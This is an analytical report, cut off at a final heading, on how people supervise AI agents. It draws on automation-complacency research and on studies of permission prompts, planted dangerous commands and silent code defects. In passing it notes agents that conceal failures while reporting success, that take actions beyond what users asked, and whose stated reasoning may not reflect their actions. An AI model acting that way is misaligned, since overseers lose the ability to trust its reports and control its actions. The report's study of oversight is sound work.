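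Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February 2026 and connected it to its customer records, support tickets and data warehouse. Before auto mode, staff maintained lists of approved commands by hand. Most of the engineers who work with Evan Magnussen, the platform engineering manager, now use auto mode in every session. The agent takes a task, researches it, checks its own assumptions and writes the code, pausing only if it needs information it can't find. Magnussen is confident in this because the workflows are fairly standard and the company collects telemetry, an automatic record of what the agents do. But he has told auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't like the agent to act for him in communication with other people.

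All three companies dropped approvals for routine commands, and the engineers kept them where a mistake would affect another person or a live system. At the company level, Gusto filters its agents' connections to outside tools, and Garner chose its standard workflows. But several of the remaining checks are personal choices, because Zhou, Kunsman and Magnussen each set their own exceptions. Kunsman has to switch modes before he touches production infrastructure, and he could forget. If he gradually stopped switching, Gusto would move up a level of autonomy there without anyone having decided to.

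### Health care and retail

Hospitals offer a contrast, partly because a wrong action can harm a patient. Rakesh Jain, who directs cloud and AI engineering at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, told a Fortune conference in December 2025 that agents could speed up decisions but that doctors had to validate everything before any action. "There has to be a human involved in it," he said, according to Gerut. This is a stated policy, and it doesn't specify how long a doctor spends on each case. The group was also waiting to see what its software suppliers would build before making its own agents, so it had not yet tested the policy much.

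Pan and colleagues describe in more detail an anonymous healthcare system run by an organization they had no ties to. Its agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and finally identifies risks. A second model rates the confidence of each output. Experts review the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest.

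This team chooses cases for review mainly by how unsure the second model is, rather than by the amount of money, as the refund shop did. When that model is confident but wrong, the random sample is the team's only routine way to find the error. The sample also lets the team estimate how many errors get through. The team needs that estimate because it otherwise learns of mistakes late, when the insurer refuses to pay or a patient's approval is delayed.

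Lowe's, the US home improvement chain, gave each of its 250,000 shop workers an assistant that knows the company's products. The assistant mainly supplies information, and the worker decides what to tell the customer. Elsewhere in the company, agents multiplied faster than anyone could keep track of them. Chandhu Nair, Lowe's senior vice president for data and AI, compared this to hiring a lot of people without a personnel department. He also said it was hard to trace who would be responsible if something went wrong. A company without a list of its agents can't easily say how much autonomy it has given them.

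### What employees do with the rules

In the Avanade survey, 45% of managers believed that people in their organization used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable, and 31% reported the use of tools the company had not approved. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading business information to an AI app despite understanding the security risk, and added that "blocking access doesn't work". The settings of the company's official agent would not show this kind of use, so an organization can have a strict approval rule that doesn't cover much of its AI use.

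Slow approval gives people a reason to bypass it. Among the same managers, 87% wanted faster authorization of AI projects, and 91% of those also thought the company needed a more effective way to approve, monitor and control AI. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 75% of the 1,667 senior executives IBM surveyed between April and June 2026 said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. Some of those delays presumably came from checks working as intended.

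Official reviews can also become less thorough without anyone breaking a rule. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers restricted the agent beforehand, planned with it, watched it as it ran and inspected the finished work. But they found agent-written code difficult to review, and some took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, even though tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. A company that requires a developer to review every change would still count a change checked this way as reviewed.

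Decision-makers in the SAS survey cited an insufficient explanation more than twice as often as a wrong answer when asked why they override an AI's decision. Rejecting a decision that nobody can explain is reasonable, but reviewers who rely on explanations may also approve a wrong refund if the agent gives a convincing reason for it.

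## Why do people stop checking a system that usually works?

People stop checking a reliable system mainly because checks rarely find a problem, while their other work produces visible results. Psychologists and engineers studied this in control rooms, cockpits and cars long before AI agents existed. They found that a run of good results can weaken oversight within half an hour. They also found conditions in which people monitor machines well, and some of the decline in checking is sensible.

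### How checking fades

Suppose the refund reviewer spends a 40-hour week on the shop's 1,000 requests, which gives her 2.4 minutes for each. If the agent is wrong in 2% of cases, she has to read 50 proposals on average to find one mistake, which takes two hours. If the agent improves until it is wrong in only 0.2% of cases, finding one takes 20 hours. Her manager sees no benefit from her reading the other 499 proposals, which were correct. If she approves proposals without reading them, the queue gets shorter and usually nothing bad happens.

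People who monitor a system that usually works start to pay attention to other things. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cited experiments on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated operator of an automated industrial plant cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs an alarm to detect problems, and someone still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Plants traditionally made operators keep a written log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone overseeing an AI agent can likewise click "approve" a thousand times without noticing what they are approving.

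The reviewer also loses track of what is going on when she stops following the work. Bainbridge observed that people who run a plant by hand keep a mental picture of it, made up of predictions and decisions they will need later. The picture takes time to build, so operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the refund shop, an employee who reads every case knows that a courier lost a van-load of parcels on Tuesday, so forty claims on Thursday don't surprise her. If the agent has been handling the cases, she can't tell at a glance whether the forty claims are honest.

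She is then unprepared for the first serious failure. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. An operator who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again, and can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction she made herself. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. AI agents can similarly hide an error by working around it and reporting success, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose reports conceal failures.

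Human factors researchers call this loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Mitchell and colleagues think it applies to anyone who approves an agent's actions. To judge an action properly, the approver needs to keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done. The approver also has to switch from quick, habitual judgement to slow analysis, which people find hard in the middle of a task.

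Bainbridge thought the job itself was badly designed, because a company automates a decision when the machine makes it better than a person, then asks a person to confirm that the machine is right. She also noted that the operators of her day had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The refund shop will have the same problem when it hires a reviewer who has never decided a refund herself. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

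Her paper is a short argument that relies on other people's studies, and one of her own anecdotes complicates it. At one automated plant, the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present, so skilled people don't always hand over their work as soon as they can.

### The flight simulator experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people watch a machine less closely when its reliability never changes. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described one of these experiments, with 24 adults, in more detail.

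Each participant simultaneously kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer drifted away from the centre of its gauge. The software usually detected and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key.

For some participants, the software missed the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either two (87.5% reliability) or seven (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also said that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

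In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. The people with variable software caught more of its failures in every later block, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. The constant group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the researchers switched the software off, so participants had to find every fault themselves. The constant group improved but still found fewer faults than the variable group.

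When the software's reliability stayed constant, whether it missed two faults per block or seven made no significant difference. This suggests that people stopped watching because the software always behaved the same way, rather than because it was especially good. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that people would form a fixed view of a device when they first encountered it and that repetition would reinforce this view. But the study had only 24 people across four conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

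When an agent's error rate stays at 2% for months, its reviewer has the same kind of steady experience but sees far fewer errors. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could also limit performance with software that was at least 99% reliable, but they didn't test this. At 99% reliability, their software would have missed about one fault an hour.

When watching the gauges was the participants' only job, they detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability was constant. Constant reliability therefore hurt detection only when other work competed for their attention. But each session lasted only half an hour, so this result is weak evidence about how well a reviewer who does nothing else all day would detect failures.

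The 2010 research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review found that automation bias also affects both groups, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. This bias leads people to miss problems that the system didn't flag (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice (errors of commission).

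Automation bias can affect teams too, so adding a second approver may help less than a company expects. If two reviewers each catch 40% of wrong refunds independently, together they catch 64%. But if both rely on the agent's persuasive summary, they will tend to miss the same refunds, and the second reviewer may catch few that the first missed.

### When checking less makes sense

A reviewer's time costs money, so checking less isn't always a lapse. If the only aim is to avoid losses, a check is worth making when

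chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the refund agent is wrong in 2% of cases, the reviewer catches 90% of errors when she reads carefully, and each check takes 2.4 minutes of her time, which costs $1. Checking is then worth the cost only for refunds above about $56, so the shop's decision to auto-approve those under $50 looks sensible. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.2%, the threshold rises to about $556. A reviewer who then approves a $60 refund without checking it has used her time well, even if the refund turns out to be wrong and she may look complacent.

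Complacency can make less checking seem justified, because a reviewer who approves mostly from habit misses errors and makes the error rate look lower than it is. If a true rate of 2% looked like 0.8%, the shop would calculate that only refunds above about $139 were worth checking. It would then stop checking refunds between $56 and $139, which are still worth checking.

The researchers had also told people in the simulator to concentrate on their other two jobs, the joystick and the fuel, which gave them a reason to neglect the gauges. But the group with constant software did no better at those jobs than the group with variable software, even though the variable group caught many more failures. If the constant group had been saving its attention for the other jobs, it would probably have done somewhat better at them.

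A short period of automation can be harmless. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three simulator tasks for ten minutes, then returned it to manual control, and repeated this four times. People did not do significantly worse at the task when they got it back, although only six people were tested on each task. Too much checking can also do harm. Bainbridge describes a study in which people still made every decision themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work, and overall results were worse than without the computer.

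### Drivers over four weeks

Companies give agents more freedom over months, much longer than a laboratory session lasts. Research on partly automated cars (level 2 on the SAE scale) provides some evidence over longer periods. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them driving. The car's Pilot Assist system keeps it in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.

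IIHS has since corrected errors in how its analysts coded the video for *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). In the corrected figures, ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist after a month as at the beginning. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed 29 drivers in three groups and published the underlying percentages. In the table, distraction means visible activities such as handling a phone, eating or grooming, and each cell gives the share of driving time in weeks 1–2, then in weeks 3–4.

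| Group | Distracted, driving manually | Distracted, with Pilot Assist | Both hands off, with Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% → 16.8% | 5.7% → 18.8% | 0.5% → 6.2% | 1.6 → 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% → 9.6% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 0.1% → 0.0% | 2.4 → 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% → 18.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% | 1.5% → 2.0% | 18.0 → 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B were distracted less with Pilot Assist than when they drove manually, perhaps because they were watching an unfamiliar system. By the last two weeks, they were distracted more with it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time throughout, so they either lost their initial caution very quickly or never had any.

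The ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist on highways for only about an hour between them in the last two weeks, so the 6.2% amounts to less than four minutes in total with both hands off the wheel. The odds of driving hands-free were 9.6 times as high as in the first two weeks, but the plausible range is 2.7 to 33. In its correction, IIHS says that drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off, but that figure probably comes from a comparison with manual driving, for which Reagan and colleagues report 17.4 in group A. Group B's drivers almost never took both hands off, which shows that people can follow a rule exactly while their attention is elsewhere.

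Group C's members did more highway driving than groups A and B, and their cars, unlike the others', had received two software updates. Their training stressed the system's benefits, while groups A and B heard more about its limits. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that heavy exposure to roads where the system performs well may have led to distraction sooner. The training could also have contributed, and the study cannot separate these causes.

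Drivers remained more attentive when they still had to steer. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) found that drivers who used only adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, were no more disengaged than when they drove manually. Drivers also choose when to switch automation on. Cooper and colleagues found that automation did not by itself increase fatigue or fidgeting, and that drivers used it in undemanding conditions where they were already at risk of fatigue. Some of the distraction in the Volvos may therefore have come from easy roads. This affects comparisons with manual driving more than the change over time, unless drivers also became choosier about when to use Pilot Assist.

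People can learn to respond to reminders to pay attention without becoming more attentive. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. When the steering wheel didn't sense their hands, the car displayed a reminder, which they could dismiss by turning the wheel slightly. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64% because drivers had learned to respond just in time. Around the reminders, they also looked away and did other things more often than they had at first. A company that counted only escalated warnings would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive. Counting clicks on an AI agent's permission prompts can mislead in the same way.

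### Google's commuters

Google had seen similar behaviour several years earlier and changed its plans because of it. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), published when the company was still Google's self-driving car project, describes a trial that began in autumn 2012. Employees who volunteered drove a Lexus to the freeway, settled into a lane and switched on the self-driving feature. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew a camera was filming them.

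Crider (2020) reports that dozens of people with long highway commutes tested Google's autopilot driving feature. They liked it, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family after work. But another tester, traveling at 65 miles per hour, turned around to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that others napped, put on makeup or used their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. Waymo concluded that people trust technology "very quickly once they see it works".

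The company considered ways to keep drivers engaged but doubted they could take over safely. It cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a study from the US road safety regulator in which some took up to 17 seconds. At highway speed, a car covers more than a quarter of a mile in 17 seconds. Even a driver who reacts in time may not understand the traffic around her well enough to do the right thing. CleanTechnica (2017), which dates the filmed tests to 2013, quotes Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, saying drivers had "lost contextual awareness". Krafcik said that within a couple of days of the napping incident, the company decided to work only on cars that need no human intervention.

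Google's drivers had clear instructions, a camera on them and their own lives at stake, and some still stopped watching. This fits the 2010 review's finding that instructions do not prevent automation bias. But Waymo published anecdotes rather than counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether most of the drivers stopped watching or only a few. Waymo also told the story to explain why it chose to build fully self-driving cars, and said another reason was to help people who cannot drive.

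### Which of these conditions apply to office agents

Office reviewers can often work at their own pace. In the simulator, a missed fault disappeared after ten seconds, but a refund proposal stays pending while the employee opens the order record or asks a colleague. She also gets a permission prompt when a decision is due. Bainbridge's half-hour limit therefore applies less to her than to an engineer watching an agent's commands scroll past or an employee monitoring a running list of payments. If her queue is full, though, she may have little control over her pace.

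Companies can also reverse or stop many of an agent's actions. Bainbridge thought an operator could take over if the process could safely be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. If shutting down was simple and cheap, she advised doing it automatically. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. A refund agent is easy to pause, but an agent halfway through changing a live database is more like an aircraft in flight, which someone has to stabilize because it can't stop. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be reliably undone.

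Agents also leave logs. A reviewer can go back through the customer's message, the order and the agent's steps, whereas a driver who looks up from her phone has to work out the traffic from what she sees at that moment. A good log can restore some of the understanding the reviewer lost while not following the work, and it lets a second person audit a sample later. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents' records are long, dense and spread across components that can change or disappear. They also cite evidence that an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions.

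In other respects, it is harder to stay alert in an office. Participants in the simulator could see a faulty pointer leave the centre of its gauge, and it jumped back at once when they caught the fault. A reviewer can't tell a wrong refund from a correct one without opening the order record, and if she approves a wrong one, she may never hear about it. She therefore has little chance to discover that she has become careless. She also has much less at stake personally than a driver on a freeway.

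The effect of competing demands on attention applies most directly to AI agents. People in the simulator supervised the software well when they had nothing else to do, but companies adopt agents largely so that employees can do other work. An engineer who starts three agents and then answers his email is dividing his attention in the same way as the participants who missed the failures.

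## Do people who use AI agents longer supervise them better?

People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience, but there is little evidence that they do it better. Experienced users individually approve fewer actions and interrupt the agent more often while it works. When researchers planted dangerous commands or hidden defects in an agent's work, people missed most of them. In the one experiment that compared frequent and occasional users, the frequent users caught no more of these problems than the occasional users did.

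### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study found that people who had used Claude Code for more sessions were more likely to let it run without approving each action, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops), compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

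Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring", which would mean that people learn when to intervene. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same result less favourably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These users still leave the agent alone in about 91% of turns.

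Some of the rise may come from how people object rather than how often. A user who dislikes an action can reject it at the permission prompt, which presumably doesn't count as an interruption. With auto-approve on, she has to interrupt the agent to object. If the refund reviewer used to decline five proposals a day and now stops the agent five times a day, her interruptions have risen from zero to five even though she is no more watchful.

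By a rough calculation, the change of setting could explain the whole rise only if people interrupted 21% of turns with auto-approve on and 1% with it off, regardless of experience. Those are the rates needed for the average to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approve went from 20% to 40% of use. Such a big gap seems unlikely, so the change of setting probably explains only part of the rise.

Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approvals. The beginners and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. The auto-approve figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged at least about five a day. People who used the agent only occasionally or gave up on it appear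 only among the beginners.

When users interrupted the agent, they seem to have been trying mostly to get a task done properly and quickly, rather than looking out for danger. Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had already received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). These five reasons cover only 68% of interruptions, and some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

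Developers gave similar reasons in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 users of coding agents. 65% selected that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, 51% changes beyond what they had requested, and only 34% a risky or destructive command. These categories overlap, since an agent that does more than its user asked can be dangerous. Still, a user can become very good at noticing that the agent has misunderstood her without getting any better at noticing a command that would leak a password.

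Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic treats this fall as good news because employees got better results with less effort, but it also treats more interruptions among customers as a good sign. Both readings could be right, since the agent was also improving. But if a rise and a fall can both be good signs, neither count measures how well people supervise.

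Data from outside the company support the same conclusion. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they pushed back after it had finished, for example by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%, while the interruption rate stayed about the same. This is a trend across all users, so it can't show whether individuals change with experience.

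The developers pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly everything as when they wrote the code themselves. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in code the agent wrote almost entirely, compared with 0.12 in code people wrote alone. The two kinds of code may come from different projects, so the agent may not account for the whole difference. Still, the developers' frequent objections did not make the agent's code as secure as the human code.

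Users may also be least involved where the work is hardest to check. Anthropic studied agents that other companies had built on its models and found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Its classifier sometimes registered human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

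### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many of them click by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. We can't tell from the approval rate alone how carefully users review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of proposed actions were wrong. In the refund shop, where 2% of proposals are wrong, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors and never rejects a correct refund approves 98.2% of proposals. If she works from habit and catches only 40%, she approves 99.2%, a difference her manager would hardly notice.

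Users respond very differently to an agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them, so at least some users must be reading them. A plan appears once, in ordinary language, before the work begins, while permission prompts can interrupt a session dozens of times. People also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step.

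Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so a rule that allows any Python program in effect exempts almost every tool, though the user may believe she has exempted only one.

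Such a rule also applies in later sessions unless she remembers to remove it. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with checks bypassed. It published these figures to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had a reason to choose figures that made manual approval look weak.

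Bypassing checks can be sensible if the agent works in a sandbox where it can't do much harm. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, 76.6% reported looking more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% reported doing so for unexpected requests. Calibrated trust should work this way, with people giving most of their attention to the actions that matter most.

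But a third of the same respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the real share is higher. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee said that requests defeat the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Growing familiarity therefore taught some people which requests deserved a closer look, but it also led some to stop checking requests.

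Wu and colleagues found more signs of complacency than of calibration. In their survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% among everyone else. Even a developer who inspects every line of the finished code may not know that the agent read a file of passwords, because reading the file leaves no trace in the code.

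Developers who reported granting agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. More safeguards might be expected if experienced developers were moving from approving actions to active monitoring. Of the developers aware of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who know about the problems may have riskier jobs or use agents in ways the survey didn't capture, so the knowledge didn't necessarily make anyone careless.

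If trust is well calibrated, it should also vary with the task. But across 11 kinds of work, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave the agent, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. How much a company's agent is trusted may therefore depend largely on who is using it. The other 70% of the variation could include people's own judgements about where their agent works well, so the result doesn't rule out calibration. All these answers are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, hurried answers and other suspect responses.

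Some companies expect approvals to disappear. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), a report on a software company's own agent, describes human oversight as a temporary scaffold that developers "shed at their own pace", and approval as a good way for newcomers to calibrate their trust. But developers set that pace by how comfortable they feel, and they may feel comfortable because they have missed the agent's mistakes.

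Engineers sometimes learn from such mistakes when they discover them. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), engineers were asked about their work at two points in time and described sceptical checking at both. One participant, who had received completely wrong templates, admitted having been "overconfident in the output". This supports the idea that engineers calibrate their trust with experience, but such learning depends on finding the errors, and the engineers' accounts can't show how many they missed.

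### A dangerous command for 1,053 testers

Surveys and usage logs can't measure the catch rate, but researchers can measure it by planting a wrong action and watching how people respond. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

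Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding a person to the automated reviewer would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. People refused about 15% of the commands the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so in this trial they offered little protection where it failed.

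The testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. Habit may have contributed to the decline, but most of the weakness was there from the start, since the testers missed about 83% of the early commands before they had much time to form a habit.

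The evidence for a decline is weaker than the evidence for the low starting rate. The decline is consistent with complacency, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare people who saw it early with others who saw it late and don't track changes in the same person. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the vendor chose the timing at random. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly would also have reached the fiftieth sooner, so the later group may have been more careless from the start.

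The testers also had little to lose, because they were working on someone else's code in an artificial environment. A developer might hesitate longer over a command that would delete her own project. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated. With 1,053 participants, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, so the larger uncertainty is whether people behave the same way at work.

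The comparison should be treated with caution because Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and announced the result while making it the default. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have caught 100%. In his post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals tire people out and that the automated reviewer is the better choice. He also points out that it missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

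For the independent experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, errands and a trip to the airport. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught.

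Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language, had no other work to do and finished in about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions they saw were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session. People in the earlier flight simulator experiments also caught failures well when their only job was to watch the gauges. Yan's participants had no time to become complacent, so the result shows how well people can review an agent under good conditions, not how well they review it after months of use.

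Going beyond the request is sometimes harmless. Many users would probably be glad if the assistant called the airport to confirm their flight, and 88% approved when it offered to. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

Another 35 of Yan's participants first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action that went beyond the request, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among participants who had to decide on every action. The two groups did not see quite the same prompts, because "allow" and "never" rules removed some. Still, people who choose "ask" may want to decide case by case rather than planning to refuse.

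### Defects that pass the tests

A dangerous command is visible on the screen, but a mistake in an agent's finished work can go unnoticed unless someone looks for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people look for such mistakes. They gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. Each round had one task where the agent's first attempt was correct, one where it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and one where it had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, they saw how well their three solutions had actually done.

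In one task, which resembled the refund shop's work, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and a refund of the same amount, which should total zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second round, since more than 90% had already done so in the first. But more of their checks addressed a requirement that the code might have broken, and they recognized the defect more often when their checks exposed it. This supports the idea that people can learn to supervise an agent within an hour or two, if someone tells them what they missed.

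The feedback may not explain all of the improvement, because every participant received it and no group had only the practice. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", which an employee has less reason to expect in the agent's everyday work. Success also depended heavily on how hard the defect was to find, and ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The improvement remained when Dissanayake and colleagues accounted for differences between tasks.

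Participants rarely sensed that they had missed something. In 34 of 43 failures with a confidence rating (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Although they got better at finding defects after the feedback, they got no better at knowing when they had missed one, and their average confidence on tasks with silent defects barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. A manager therefore won't learn much by asking the refund reviewer whether she is sure. He would learn more from how long she took, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not.

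More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, and people who often delegated long tasks to an agent were no more thorough or successful than those who seldom did. With 36 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no evidence that people become good supervisors simply by using agents a lot, and knowledge of the work itself seems to matter more.

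A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when they had completed one correct task in between. That single good result may have restored their trust and made them complacent. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user described the same process: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

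The 9% comes from six people, and resolving one more defect would have doubled it to 18%. Participants also resolved about the same share of silent defects before they saw a visible failure (39%) as afterwards (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues therefore call the fading effect suggestive rather than conclusive. It would matter a lot if it also occurs at work, where a good agent produces hundreds of correct results between visible failures.

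### When agents damage files

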